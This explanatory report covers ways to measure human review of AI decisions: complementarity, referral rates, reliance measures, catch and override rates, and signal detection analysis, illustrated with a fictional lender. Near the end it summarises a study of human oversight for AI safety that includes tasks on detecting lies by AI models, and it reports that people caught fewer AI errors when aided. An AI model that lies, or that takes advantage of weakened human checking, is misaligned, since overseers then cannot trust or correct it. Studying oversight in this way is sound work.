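Baek, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *AI Agents for Inventory Control*, ran a classroom experiment in which 69 participants played a stock-ordering game. In each round, an AI agent saw the recommendation of a conventional inventory formula, then recommended how much to order and explained why. Participants who saw both recommendations and the explanation before making the final decision averaged 0.534 on a normalised profit score. The better of the human and AI baselines averaged 0.484, so the team's profit was about 10% higher, a difference very unlikely to be due to chance. People seem to have helped by noticing what the AI missed. In one game, for example, some orders never arrived, but the AI sometimes kept counting them as stock in transit.

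Participants in the "human alone" baseline also saw the formula's recommendation, so the experiment shows what the AI agent added for people who already had a simpler tool. In another arm, the AI placed the orders and participants could only give it guidance every four rounds. That arm scored 0.464, slightly below the 0.482 of the AI without any human, so the benefit depended on letting people make each decision.

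Baek and colleagues also point out that a team can beat both members on average without anyone benefiting from working together. Suppose the AI scores 80, and half of the reviewers score 70 alone and half score 90. If the weaker reviewers copy the AI and the stronger ones ignore it, the team averages 85, which beats both the AI's 80 and the reviewers' average of 80. But no reviewer beats both the AI's score and their own solo score. The lender could get the same result by replacing its weaker reviewers with the AI.

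To test for this, the researchers compared the spread of scores among people who worked with the AI and people who didn't. They calculated that at least 30% to 60% of participants, depending on the game, did better with the AI than either they or the AI would have done alone. These estimates are imprecise, and the lowest has a 95% interval from 12% to 58%. The average benefit per person was clearly positive in only one of the three games.

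### When a team can beat both members

If the reviewer corrects $K$ of the AI's errors and changes $S$ of its right decisions to wrong ones, the team makes $K - S$ more right decisions than the AI, so it beats the AI if $K$ is greater than $S$. If the AI is more accurate than the reviewer, a team that beats the AI also beats the reviewer. *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?* (Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi, 2026) proves this and the corresponding result for a more accurate reviewer, who has to gain more right decisions from the advice than they lose. The paper also gives a general condition that covers reviewers who sometimes change an answer on which they and the AI agreed.

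The condition gets harder to meet as the AI improves, because there are fewer errors to correct and more right decisions that the reviewer could wrongly change. If the AI makes 150 errors and 850 right decisions, the reviewer must be at least 5.7 times as likely to change a wrong decision as a right one, and if the AI is 99% accurate, at least 99 times as likely.

Campagner and colleagues applied their conditions to seven studies in which clinicians made a diagnosis, saw an AI's answer and then made a final decision. In three of the studies, clinicians using the AI were more accurate than either the clinicians or the AI alone. In one of these, seven orthopaedic surgeons looked for spinal fractures in X-rays. The surgeons alone were right 79% of the time and the AI alone 78%, but surgeons using the AI were right 88% of the time. In the other four studies, the AI was more accurate than the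 clinicians, who overrode it wrongly more often than rightly. In one, when radiologists reading knee scans disagreed with the AI and kept their own answer, they were right 202 times and wrong 238 times.

Campagner and colleagues call this a "dominance trap", in which a strong AI discourages people from correcting it. Their own counts better fit the explanation that clinicians lost more accuracy by ignoring good advice than by following bad advice. In those four studies, clinicians who were wrong at first kept their answer despite correct advice 59% to 84% of the time, while those who were right at first switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice only 9% to 15% of the time. Having to commit to a diagnosis before seeing the AI's may have made them more reluctant to change it.

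Another limit is the correlation between the two members' errors. If their error rates are $e_R$ and $e_{AI}$ and the correlation is $\rho$, the share of cases that both get wrong is

$$e_R e_{AI} + \rho\sqrt{e_R(1-e_R)\,e_{AI}(1-e_{AI})}$$

For the lender, $\rho$ is 0.25 and both members are wrong in 7% of cases. If their errors were independent, both would be wrong in only 3.3% of cases, and the ceiling would rise from 93% to 96.7%. If $\rho$ were about 0.79, the reviewer would make every error the AI makes, and the ceiling would fall to the AI's own 85%. A lender that trains its AI on its officers' past decisions may therefore get an accurate AI whose errors its officers can't correct.

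In *When Can Human-AI Teams Outperform Individuals?*, Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026) study rules that combine two members' answers using only their confidence. Under a standard model of how confidence relates to accuracy, they show that no such rule can beat the better member if the correlation between the members' errors is above a certain threshold. Above it, the members disagree mainly in cases where neither has much evidence, so their confidence can't be used to tell who is right. For two members who are each right slightly more than half the time, the threshold roughly equals their accuracy.

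The simple formula doesn't work for more accurate members. For two members who are each 80% accurate, it gives a correlation threshold of 3.2, but a correlation can't exceed 1, so the lender can't use the formula to tell whether its own team could succeed. The result also doesn't cover reviewers who look for new evidence, such as a loan officer who phones the applicant. It is a reason to check whether confidence separates right answers from wrong ones before using confidence to choose between the members' answers.

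### Objections to complementarity as the standard

*Epistemology Gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* (Ferrario, Facchini and Durán, 2026) argues that complementarity shouldn't be the sole standard for human-in-the-loop systems. Complementarity compares the team only with its own members, so a team that is right 55% of the time has it if each member alone is right 50% of the time. Evaluators can establish it only after they know the correct answers, so it can't help a reviewer decide the current case. It may also disappear when the AI is updated or the applicants change.

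A team can also be more accurate than the AI overall but less accurate for one group. The lender's team makes 12 more correct decisions than the AI in group A (534 against 522) and 10 fewer in group B (318 against 328). The total gain of two decisions satisfies the definition of complementarity, but applicants in group B would get more accurate decisions from the AI alone.

Complementarity also doesn't measure the size of the gain or the work needed to achieve it. If the lender's reviewer spent half an hour on each application, as officers at the Zhejiang lender do, the team would spend 500 hours to get two more decisions right. Ferrario and colleagues recommend "efficient complementarity", which accounts for the time, training and effort behind a gain. They would treat past complementarity as one piece of evidence that a process is reliable, alongside how well it meets professional standards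 and how stable it is.

These objections are convincing against using complementarity alone, but it is still worth measuring. An organisation that justifies human review as a way to make decisions more accurate can test that claim by comparing the team's accuracy with the AI's. If it keeps a reviewer for another reason, such as a legal requirement or the chance to hear an applicant's side, a team that only matches the AI may be good enough.

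### How much review a target accuracy requires

In a referral arrangement, people see only some of the cases, so the useful question is how many they must review for the whole system to be accurate enough. Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *READY or Not*, developed a method for answering it at Scale AI, a company that supplies training data and evaluations to AI developers. If the AI keeps a share $c$ of cases and gets a share $a$ of them right, and reviewers get a share $a_h$ of the referred cases right, the accuracy of the whole system is

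$$R = c\,a + (1-c)\,a_h$$

Suppose the lender's AI decides the 700 applications it is most confident about and refers the other 300 to reviewers. It gets 644 of the 700 right (92%) and would have got 206 of the 300 right (68.7%). If reviewers decide the 300 with 78% accuracy, the system makes 878 correct decisions, compared with 850 for the AI alone. If their accuracy is 65%, the system does worse than the AI alone. For the whole system to reach a target of 90%, reviewers would need to be right about 85% of the time. Their 78% accuracy on all applications probably overstates their accuracy on the referred ones, because cases that are hard for the AI tend to be hard for people too.

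Chatrath and colleagues tested 16 AI systems on 750 questions about patient records, such as whether a patient developed a kidney injury within 48 hours of a scan. Each AI stated its confidence in its answer, and answers below a confidence threshold went to a clinician. The researchers set the threshold on half the cases and tested it on the other half. A system passed only if the lower 95% confidence bound on its accuracy was at least 76%. The researchers aimed five points above this target when setting the threshold, because 95% of the settings they tried passed with that margin and only 46% passed without it.

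OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 were almost equally accurate on their own, at 72.8% and 72.5%. But GPT-5.4 had to refer 39.2% of cases to meet the target, and Sonnet 5 only 29.6%. A hospital with 10,000 cases a year would have 960 fewer to review with Sonnet 5. Sonnet 5 needed less review because its confidence better distinguished its right answers from its wrong ones. Given a right and a wrong answer chosen at random, Sonnet 5 was more confident in the right one about 68% of the time and GPT-5.4 about 60% of the time, counting ties as half.

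The share of cases an AI must refer for human review to meet a single target can mislead when the AI uses only a few confidence values. Gemini 3.1 Pro, a Google model, gave only five different values, and no threshold short of referring every case met the target. Two other models were both 66.4% accurate, but the one with the more informative confidence had to refer 61.9% of cases, compared with 33.9% for the other, because its nearest usable threshold overshot the target by 11 points. Evaluators should therefore compare systems over a range of targets.

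A lender or hospital with limited time for review must also choose which cases to review first. *Risk Is Not Review Value* (2026) argues that this choice should depend on how likely an error is, how much impact it would have, whether a reviewer could do anything about it, and how much effort checking takes. For example, a lender should review a $500,000 loan with a 10% chance of being wrongly approved before a $5,000 loan with a 40% chance.

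The review shares in *READY or Not* also depend on the assumption that reviewers would get 90% of the referred cases right. No clinician reviewed those cases. *READY or Not* calculates that the setting for Sonnet 5 would still pass the test if reviewers were right 68% of the time, while the setting for GPT-5.4 would need about 81%. A hospital could check whether its clinicians are accurate enough by having them decide a sample of referred cases with known answers.

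## Measuring how reviewers use the AI's advice

Reliance measures describe how often reviewers follow the AI's advice, and whether they follow it when it is right and reject it when it is wrong. Unlike trust questionnaires, which measure attitudes, they record behaviour. Most reliance measures need a sequential design, in which the reviewer answers before seeing the AI's output.

At the fictional lender, the reviewer's first answer matched the AI's advice on 770 applications and differed on 230. The AI was right in 150 of those disagreements and the reviewer in the other 80. After seeing the advice, the reviewer switched to the AI's answer in 120 of the 150 cases where the AI was right and in 48 of the 80 where it was wrong. If the reviewer never changed an answer that matched the advice, they made 700 + 120 + 32 = 852 right decisions, where 700 is the number of matching answers that were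 right.

### Agreement and switching

*Knowing About Knowing* (2023), a study of how people's illusions about their own competence affect their reliance on AI, uses two simple measures:

$$\text{agreement fraction} = \frac{\text{final decisions that match the AI}}{\text{all decisions}} = \frac{938}{1000} = 93.8\%$$

$$\text{switch fraction} = \frac{\text{switches to the AI's answer}}{\text{initial disagreements}} = \frac{168}{230} = 73.0\%$$

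The agreement fraction is high mainly because the reviewer and the AI usually agreed from the start. A reviewer who ignored all the advice would still agree with the AI on 77% of decisions. The override rate, the share of decisions in which the reviewer's final answer differed from the AI's, is 6.2%.

The switch fraction leaves out the initial agreements, but it counts good and bad switches alike. A reviewer who switched 168 times could finish with anywhere from 788 right decisions, if they gave up all 80 of their right answers, to 912, if they gave up only 18. *Knowing About Knowing* therefore also reports accuracy on the initial disagreements. For the lender's reviewer this is 152 out of 230, or 66.1%, barely above the 65.2% they would have got by always following the AI.

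### Relative AI reliance and relative self-reliance

*Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice* (Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues, 2023) separates disagreements between the reviewer and the AI by which of them was right. Relative AI reliance is how often reviewers corrected a wrong first answer when the AI's advice was right, and relative self-reliance is how often they kept a right first answer when the advice was wrong.

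$$\text{relative AI reliance} = \frac{120}{150} = 80\%, \qquad \text{relative self-reliance} = \frac{32}{80} = 40\%$$

The lender's reviewer usually accepts the AI's corrections but also gives up most of their right answers when the AI disagrees. The 40% is uncertain because it comes from only 80 cases, and its 95% interval runs from about 30% to 51%.

Neither rate shows how often each kind of disagreement occurs, so averaging them is a mistake. A reviewer who scored 60% on both would have the same average as the lender's but would make only 838 right decisions. The two rates have to be weighted by the opportunity (8%) and the risk (15%):

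$$a_T - a_{AI} = 8\% \times 0.40 - 15\% \times (1 - 0.80) = 0.2\%$$

Schemmer and colleagues call reliance appropriate whenever the human and AI together perform better than either does alone. By that definition, the lender's reviewer relies on the AI appropriately, even though they abandon 60% of their correct answers when the AI's advice contradicts them. Evaluators should report both rates whenever they use this definition to judge reliance.

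In their own experiment, 200 people judged whether hotel reviews were genuine, first alone and then with an AI's advice. When the AI highlighted the words behind its answer, relative AI reliance rose from 30% to 39%. Relative self-reliance was 69% with highlighting and 72% without, which was not a significant difference. Ratings of trust in the AI were almost identical in the two groups, so a questionnaire would have missed the change. The researchers chose the reviews so that the AI was wrong on half of them, although it was normally right 86% of the time. In normal use, ignoring good advice would have led to far more mistakes by these participants than accepting bad advice.

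### Three views of the same behaviour

Researchers also report over-reliance and under-reliance rates, but they disagree on what to count. In the simplest version, over-reliance is the share of the AI's wrong outputs that the reviewer accepts, and under-reliance is the share of its correct outputs that the reviewer rejects. At the lender, over-reliance is 79% (118 out of 150) and under-reliance is 3.5% (30 out of 850).

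However, the reviewer had already made 70 of those 118 mistakes before seeing the advice. If over-reliance means giving up a right answer for a wrong one, only 48 cases count. These are 60% of the cases in which the reviewer was right at first and the AI was wrong, 21% of all disagreements (Raees and Papangelis's formula) and 4.8% of all applications. The same reviewer can therefore have an over-reliance rate of 5% or 79%, so the rate means little unless its denominator is reported.

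Raees and Papangelis trace these differences to three views of appropriate reliance. The traditional view, used in 10 of their 22 experiments, compares the final decision with the advice, regardless of the reviewer's first answer. The appropriateness view, also used in 10, comes from Schemmer and colleagues and covers only cases where the reviewer's first answer differed from the advice. The dominance view, used in two, comes from Cabitza and colleagues (2023) and measures whether the AI's influence on the reviewer was beneficial or detrimental.

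| First answer | AI's advice | Final decision | Lender's cases | Traditional | Appropriateness | Dominance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | 70 | Over-reliance | Not counted | Detrimental reliance |
| Wrong | Wrong | Right | 0 | Appropriate | Not counted | Beneficial under-reliance |
| Wrong | Right | Wrong | 30 | Under-reliance | Incorrect self-reliance | Detrimental self-reliance |
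| Wrong | Right | Right | 120 | Appropriate | Correct AI reliance | Beneficial over-reliance |
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | 48 | Over-reliance | Incorrect AI reliance | Detrimental over-reliance |
| Right | Wrong | Right | 32 | Appropriate | Correct self-reliance | Beneficial self-reliance |
| Right | Right | Wrong | 0 | Under-reliance | Not counted | Detrimental under-reliance |
| Right | Right | Right | 700 | Appropriate | Not counted | Beneficial reliance |

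The views differ most on the 70 shared mistakes. Schemmer and colleagues leave them out because nobody can tell whether the reviewer relied on the AI or on their own judgement. This makes sense for measuring whether the advice changed anyone's mind. The catch rate does count these cases, in which the applicants still got a wrong decision and the AI's agreement may have discouraged the reviewer from looking again.

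Labels can mislead too. The 120 corrections count as appropriate under the traditional view but as "beneficial over-reliance" under the dominance view, so a study that reports a lot of over-reliance may be describing good decisions.

For yes-or-no decisions, the traditional view counts reliance as appropriate whenever the final decision is right. The lender's total is therefore 852, the same as its accuracy, and includes 700 cases in which the reviewer may have paid no attention to the advice. A combined score can also rise without people getting better at handling bad advice. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), explanations raised appropriate reliance by 2.1 percentage points with one form of advice and 3.8 points with another. But participants overrode wrong advice 37.7% of the time with explanations and 40.0% without them, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

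The dominance view has two measures of its own, both odds ratios. With $N$ cases in total, Casolin, Salim and Newell (2024), in *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance*, give them as

$$\text{detrimental algorithmic aversion} = \frac{30}{N-30}\cdot\frac{N-120}{120} \approx 0.23$$

$$\text{automation bias} = \frac{48}{N-48}\cdot\frac{N-32}{32} \approx 1.53$$

where the numbers are the lender's and $N$ is 1,000. An aversion ratio below 1 means that reviewers accepted right corrections more often than they refused them. An automation bias ratio above 1 means that they gave up right answers more often than they kept them. Because $N$ is large, the ratios are close to 30/120 and 48/32, so they contain almost the same information as relative AI reliance and relative self-reliance.

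### Relying too much, or on the wrong cases

Relative self-reliance of 40% is not necessarily poor, because 100% may be impossible to achieve. Some of the reviewer's correct first answers were probably lucky guesses, and someone who is guessing has good reason to defer to a more accurate AI. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) therefore compares reviewers with an ideal decision-maker who has the same information, rather than with someone who knows the correct answers.

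They define the reliance level as the share of disagreements in which the final decision follows the AI, which is the switch fraction under another name. The baseline, $R_\varnothing$, is the score from always following whichever of the two, the AI or the unaided reviewer, is better on average. The benchmark, $R$, is the score of an ideal decision-maker who sees the case and both answers, knows how often each is right in cases of that kind, and chooses between them. A further benchmark, $R^m$, is the best score possible for someone who follows the AI exactly as often as the real reviewer does. If $B$ is the real reviewer's score, then

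$$\text{reliance loss} = \frac{R - R^m}{R - R_\varnothing}, \qquad \text{discrimination loss} = \frac{R^m - B}{R - R_\varnothing}$$

Reliance loss comes from following the AI too often or too rarely overall. Discrimination loss comes from following it in the wrong cases.

Suppose the lender's 230 disagreements are of two kinds, which the reviewer can tell apart. In 150 of them, the interview with the applicant added nothing to the file, and the AI was right in 130. In the other 80, the interview turned up something new, and the reviewer was right in 60. The ideal decision-maker follows the AI in all of the first 150 cases and keeps the reviewer's first answer in the other 80.

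| | Disagreements in which the decision follows the AI | Right decisions out of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Always follow the AI ($R_\varnothing$) | 100% | 850 |
| Actual reviewer ($B$) | 73% | 852 |
| Best choices at the actual reliance level ($R^m$) | 73% | 881 |
| Ideal decision-maker ($R$) | 65% | 890 |

The actual reviewer follows the AI 168 times, which is 18 times too many. Even if the reviewer chose as well as possible when to follow it, those 18 would have to come from the cases with new information, where the AI is right 25% of the time and the reviewer 75%. Following the AI in these cases reduces the expected number of right decisions by 0.5 per case, or 9 in total.

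The lender could gain at most 40 right decisions over the baseline. Reliance loss accounts for 9 of them (22.5%), discrimination loss for 29 (72.5%), and the reviewer achieves the remaining 2 (5%). Telling the reviewer to trust the AI less would recover at most 9 decisions, while helping them recognise the cases in which an interview matters could recover 29. Even the ideal decision-maker would have a relative self-reliance of only 75%, because 20 of the reviewer's 80 right answers were in ordinary cases, where following the AI was more likely to be right.

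Guo and colleagues found the same pattern when they reanalysed an experiment by Bansal and colleagues (2021), in which people answered law-school admission questions with an AI's help. Bansal and colleagues had suspected that explanations didn't help because they made people over-rely on the AI. Participants did follow the AI too often, but this hurt their performance very little. Following it on the wrong questions hurt their performance much more. In a hotel-review experiment by Lai and Tan, the AI was so much better than the participants that even an ideal decision-maker would hardly have beaten it, so the study could not have shown much complementarity.

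The framework's weak point is its benchmark. No two loan files are the same, and if an evaluator treats each as its own kind of case, the ideal decision-maker always picks the right answer and the benchmark rises to the oracle ceiling of 93%. Guo and colleagues treat this as an upper bound and group similar cases to get a lower one. Their conclusions held under both, and the lender's would too, since at the upper bound the reviewer loses 18 decisions to over-reliance and 60 to poor discrimination.

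### Weight of advice for numerical estimates

Many reviewers estimate a number, such as the chance that an applicant will repay. If $I$ is the first estimate, $A$ the AI's advice and $F$ the final estimate, then

$$\text{weight of advice} = \frac{F - I}{A - I}$$

An officer who first estimates 60%, sees the AI's estimate of 80% and settles on 70% gives the advice a weight of 0.5. A weight of 0 means that the officer ignored the advice, and 1 means that they adopted it completely. Averaging works well when two estimates are independent and equally accurate, so 0.5 is a common benchmark, but a more accurate adviser should get more weight. *Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026) reviews studies which found that people typically move only about 30% of the way towards advice, while general practitioners assessing cancer risk with an AI moved about 54%.

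The formula has no value when the first estimate equals the advice, and it behaves badly when they are close. An officer who goes from 79% to 75% after the AI suggests 80% gets a weight of −4. Researchers often replace values outside the range from 0 to 1 with the nearest limit, which hides people who overshot the advice or moved away from it. Another version always stays within the range:

$$\frac{|F - I|}{|F - A| + |F - I|}$$

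But it loses the direction of the change. If the AI suggests 80%, an officer who moves from 60% down to 40% scores 0.33, the same as one who moves from 60% up to about 67%. Both versions also ignore the correct answer. Evaluators can partly fix this by reporting the weight separately for advice that was more accurate than the officer's first estimate and advice that was less accurate.

### Pathologists under time pressure

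Rosbach and colleagues used these measures in an experiment with 28 pathology experts, most of whom had more than 15 years' experience. The experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in 20 tissue images. Two weeks later they judged the same images again, this time with an AI's estimates shown. In each round, half of the images had a 10-second time limit. The AI was highly accurate on about half of the images and made substantial errors on the others.

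With the AI, the experts' average error fell from about 14.4 percentage points to 12.0. To count overturned judgements, the researchers treated an estimate as right if it was on the correct side of 25%, the minimum for a type of DNA sequencing. In 67 of the 560 assisted estimates, experts switched from one side of 25% to the other to agree with the AI. These switches corrected a mistake 29 times and overturned a right judgement 38 times. The paper reports the 38 harmful switches, 7% of all assisted estimates, as its "automation bias rate". Harmful switches outnumbered helpful ones even though the average error fell, but a split of 38 to 29 could easily be due to chance.

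The 7% is a share of all assisted estimates, so the lender's comparable figure is 4.8%, not 60%. The 7% doesn't show how often experts gave in when they were right and the AI was wrong. Some of the 38 may also reflect ordinary inconsistency, because an expert who estimates 24% one week might say 27% two weeks later even without advice. No group repeated the task without the AI, so the experiment can't separate this inconsistency from the effect of the AI's advice.

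*Automation Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Decision-Making under Time Pressure in Computational Pathology* (Rosbach, Ganz and colleagues, 2024) reports that time pressure didn't change how often experts gave up correct judgements, which happened 19 times out of 280 both with and without a countdown. In those cases, their final estimates were off by an average of 27.8 points with the countdown and 19.4 without, but this difference is weak evidence because the cases were few and the errors varied so much. The effect was clearer across all images, where the normalised weight of advice rose from 0.48 without the countdown to 0.54 with it. In the overturned cases, it was 0.58 without the countdown and 0.65 with it.

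More experienced experts gave the AI's advice less weight. That could protect them from its errors, but it could equally make them ignore good advice, and we can't tell which from the weight alone.

### When these measures fail

Many systems, including the Zhejiang lender's, never record a first answer. Evaluators can still compare reviewers who get the AI's advice with reviewers who don't, and split the results by whether the AI was right. At the fictional lender, reviewers would be right on 53% of the AI's 150 errors without advice and 21% with it. On the 850 cases the AI gets right, advice would raise reviewers' accuracy from 82% to 96%. As in any concurrent design, these are only average effects.

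Asking for a first answer can also change what reviewers do next. *Under what influence* (Campagner, Fregosi and colleagues, 2026) found both self-anchoring and automation bias in 15,000 decisions by 330 clinicians. But Fogliato and colleagues, whose data Guo and colleagues reanalysed, found no clear difference in accuracy between people who predicted re-arrest before seeing the AI's prediction and people who saw it from the start. The lender could check for an effect by requiring first answers on a random tenth of its files. If reviewers correct more of the AI's errors on those files than on the rest, asking for a first answer is changing how they use the AI's advice.

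The measures also assume that each case has one right answer. Loans of $40,000 and $50,000 may both be reasonable, and a cut-off that makes one of them "wrong" will produce odd results. Under the pathologists' 25% rule, moving from 24% to 26% can count as overturning a right judgement, while moving from 30% to 80% when the truth is 35% doesn't count as an error. Personal and moral questions may have no correct answer. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026) cites evidence that people examine an AI's reasoning less when they agree with its conclusion, so a reviewer could copy a bad reason into a file without switching an answer.

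In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026) measured reliance on generative AI by how much people would pay to use it. Their 577 participants watched a tool attempt ten diagrams, then bid to use it on new ones, with a reward of 50 cents for each success. Average bids were 27 cents after one error, 24 after three and 21 after five. If participants had simply expected the same error rate to continue, the value of a try would have fallen from 45 cents after one error to 25 after five, so bids fell much less than the tool's record would suggest. But participants had to write their own prompts, and some may have doubted their own skill more than the tool's. The method doesn't require users to give their own answer first, but it measures their willingness to use an AI before they see its output, while a reviewer has to judge an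 output that already exists.

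## Measuring whether reviewers catch the AI's errors

Organisations often judge their reviewers by the override rate. It is easy to calculate because the system logs both the AI's output and the final decision, and nobody needs to know which was right. According to Insurance Thought Leadership's *Why Human Audits of AI Decisions Fail*, the US standards agency NIST recommends keeping statistics on overrides. The fictional lender's reviewer overrode 62 of 1,000 decisions, a rate of 6.2%, but only 32 of those overrides corrected an error, and the other 30 replaced a right decision with a wrong one.

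Evaluators can separate the two by using a different denominator for each:

$$\text{catch rate} = \frac{\text{AI errors the reviewer corrects}}{\text{all AI errors}} = \frac{32}{150} = 21.3\%$$

$$\text{false override rate} = \frac{\text{right AI outputs the reviewer spoils}}{\text{all right AI outputs}} = \frac{30}{850} = 3.5\%$$

If the AI's error rate is $e$, the override rate is $e$ times the catch rate plus $(1-e)$ times the false override rate. Reviewers with very different catch rates and false override rates can therefore have the same override rate.

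| | Errors caught | Right outputs spoiled | Override rate | Catch rate | Right final decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lender's reviewer | 32 | 30 | 6.2% | 21% | 852 |
| Reviewer who overrides only errors | 62 | 0 | 6.2% | 41% | 912 |
| Reviewer who overrides only right outputs | 0 | 62 | 6.2% | 0% | 788 |

The override rate also depends on how often the AI makes errors. If the lender's AI made half as many errors and the reviewer's habits stayed the same, the override rate would fall to 4.9%, and a manager might wrongly conclude that the reviewer had become less attentive.

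In *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, a conceptual paper on AI in software security, Ghanem (2026) suggests comparing the override rate with the AI's measured error rate. He argues that someone who never overrides a machine known to make errors isn't reviewing. The comparison works for the lender, where a reviewer with no overrides would have missed 150 errors. It works less well for a 99% accurate AI, because a reviewer who handles 50 of its cases will often see no errors. And a reviewer who overrode 15% of the lender's decisions would match the AI's error rate even if every override were wrong.

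A catch rate of 21% also needs a baseline. Before seeing the AI's advice, the lender's reviewer had the right answer in 80 of the same 150 cases, or 53%.

### Sensitivity and reluctance to object

A catch rate can fall because reviewers have become worse at telling wrong outputs from right ones, or because they have become less willing to object. Signal detection theory distinguishes these explanations. Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024) applied it to people who oversee AI in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*.

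The theory assumes that each output gives the reviewer some amount of evidence that something is wrong, such as an income figure that doesn't fit the bank statements. Wrong outputs give more evidence on average, but the two kinds overlap, because some errors look fine and some right outputs look odd. The reviewer objects when the evidence passes a threshold. Sensitivity, written $d'$, is the distance between the average evidence for wrong outputs and for right ones, in standard deviations. The criterion, $c$, is the position of the threshold relative to the midpoint between those averages, so a higher criterion means more reluctance to object. *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (2026) gives the standard formulas, which in this setting are

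$$d' = z(\text{catch rate}) - z(\text{false override rate})$$

$$c = -\tfrac{1}{2}\left[z(\text{catch rate}) + z(\text{false override rate})\right]$$

Here $z$ converts a proportion into a position on a bell curve, so that $z(0.5)$ is 0 and $z(0.84)$ is about 1. An unaided answer that differs from the AI's counts as an objection, even though the reviewer hadn't yet seen the AI's output.

| | Catch rate | False override rate | Sensitivity | Criterion |
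|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewer's unaided answers | 53.3% | 17.6% | 1.01 | 0.42 |
| Final decisions with the AI's advice | 21.3% | 3.5% | 1.01 | 1.30 |

The advice did not change the reviewer's estimated sensitivity, which is the ability to tell wrong outputs from right ones. The catch rate fell because the reviewer became much more reluctant to object. With 150 errors, each sensitivity estimate has a 95% interval of about ±0.25, so a modest change could have gone unnoticed.

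Telling the reviewer to be more suspicious could lower the criterion back to 0.42. If sensitivity stayed the same, the reviewer would then catch 48 more errors but spoil 120 more correct decisions. The lender would gain only if a missed error cost more than 2.5 times as much as a spoiled decision.

*Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026), which describes a test of how well people work with AI, gives a formula for the best threshold. If we count only the costs of mistakes, the reviewer should object when the evidence is at least $\beta^*$ times as likely to come from a wrong output as from a right one:

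$$\beta^* = \frac{\text{share of outputs that are right}}{\text{share that are wrong}} \times \frac{\text{cost of a false override}}{\text{cost of a missed error}}, \qquad c^* = \frac{\ln \beta^*}{d'}$$

If both mistakes cost the lender the same, $\beta^*$ is 850/150, or 5.7, and the best criterion is 1.71. The reviewer would then catch about 17 errors and override about 11 correct decisions, leaving 856 decisions correct. So if only accuracy matters, this reviewer objects slightly too often, despite missing 79% of the AI's errors. If a missed error costs three times as much as a false override, the best criterion is 0.63, and the reviewer should accept about 109 false overrides to catch 68 errors.

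The reviewer needs higher sensitivity to catch many more errors without overriding more correct decisions. With a sensitivity of 2 and the same false override rate of 3.5%, they would catch about 86 of the 150 errors. Gaube and colleagues distinguish two things that sensitivity depends on: whether the relevant cues reach the reviewer in time, and whether the reviewer can notice them. Even a suspicious officer can't spot an income figure that contradicts the bank statements if they see only the AI's summary. Showing the statements next to the figure would provide the cue, and practice on past errors might help the officer notice it.

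Reviewers may need more than information about the AI's general tendencies to catch its errors. In *The Effect of Informing Participants of the Response Bias*, people looked for targets with an automated recognition system that tended either to miss targets or to raise false alarms. Telling them about this tendency affected their response bias (measured by the criterion) but had no significant effect on their sensitivity.

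The formulas assume that the evidence varies equally for right and wrong outputs, which is rarely exactly true. They also fail when a rate is 0% or 100%, because $z$ is then infinite. Evaluators usually avoid this by adding 0.5 to each count and 1 to each total.

### Fewer corrections at the same overall accuracy

Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, collected 35,613 judgements from 416 people recruited online. The 3,957 questions came from eight datasets and covered tasks such as checking facts, detecting lies by AI models and judging whether a robot's plan was unsafe. Some people worked unaided. Others saw up to three possible answers from Anthropic's Claude Sonnet, each with a short rationale. Others worked with Google's Gemini, which split the task into parts and suggested answers to most of them. At least three people answered each question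 in each condition, and the most common answer was taken as the human answer.

| | Unaided | With AI help |
|---|---|---|
| Overall accuracy, Sonnet's answers shown | 62.5% | 61.7% |
| Accuracy where Sonnet alone was wrong | 36.7% | 20.6% |
| Overall accuracy, Gemini's subtasks | 62.5% | 64.5% |
| Accuracy where Gemini alone was wrong | 36.2% | 21.8% |

Overall accuracy hardly changed because people did better on the questions that the AI got right, by 7.3 points with Sonnet and 11.5 with Gemini. An evaluator who looked only at overall accuracy would have missed the loss of more than a third of the human corrections.

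In a rough signal detection analysis of these figures, sensitivity stayed about the same with Gemini's help (0.41 unaided and 0.46 aided), while the criterion rose from 0.56 to 1.01, much as at the lender. With Sonnet's answers, the criterion rose from 0.53 to 0.90, but sensitivity also fell, from 0.37 to 0.15, so people became worse at telling when Sonnet was wrong. These numbers are approximate because many questions had more than two possible answers, so someone could reject the AI's answer and still choose a wrong one.

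The researchers shuffled the answers and hid Sonnet's confidence, so deference to a top-ranked answer can't easily explain the drop with Sonnet. Still, when its top-ranked answer was wrong and another on the list was right, people rarely chose the right one. On the lie-detection questions, they chose it in only 11% of the responses that picked a listed answer.

Shi and colleagues describe their comparison as observational. They ran each condition as a separate study and have no record of assigning people at random, so the aided and unaided groups may have differed in ability. "Where Sonnet alone was wrong" refers to the model's standalone answers, not to the advice people saw. On two of the datasets, the standalone models could search the web but the assistants couldn't, so some people may have seen different errors from the ones counted.

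The team also found two mistakes in its data that had distorted the comparison. On one dataset, old ratings had given the unaided group about seven votes per question instead of three, which made its majority answer more accurate. On another, the software had discarded 26% of the unaided answers because people had typed them in an unexpected format. Evaluators who compare catch rates between conditions should check that each condition has the same number of reviewers per case and loses few answers.

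Splitting results by whether the AI was right is useful in other designs too. In *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, people read X-rays and then saw an AI's feedback. Their accuracy rose by 13.4 points where the AI was right and fell by 4.8 points where it was wrong (9.6 points among students).

### When the AI starts to fail

Reviewers may also have to notice when a system that used to work breaks down. Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues tested this in *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics* (2026) with 48 physicians, 18 of them final-year medical students. Each classified 40 heart recordings as normal or abnormal with an AI's help. The physicians read that the AI was 96% accurate, but it was right on 90% of the first ten recordings, 60% of the next ten, 50% of the third ten and none of the last ten.

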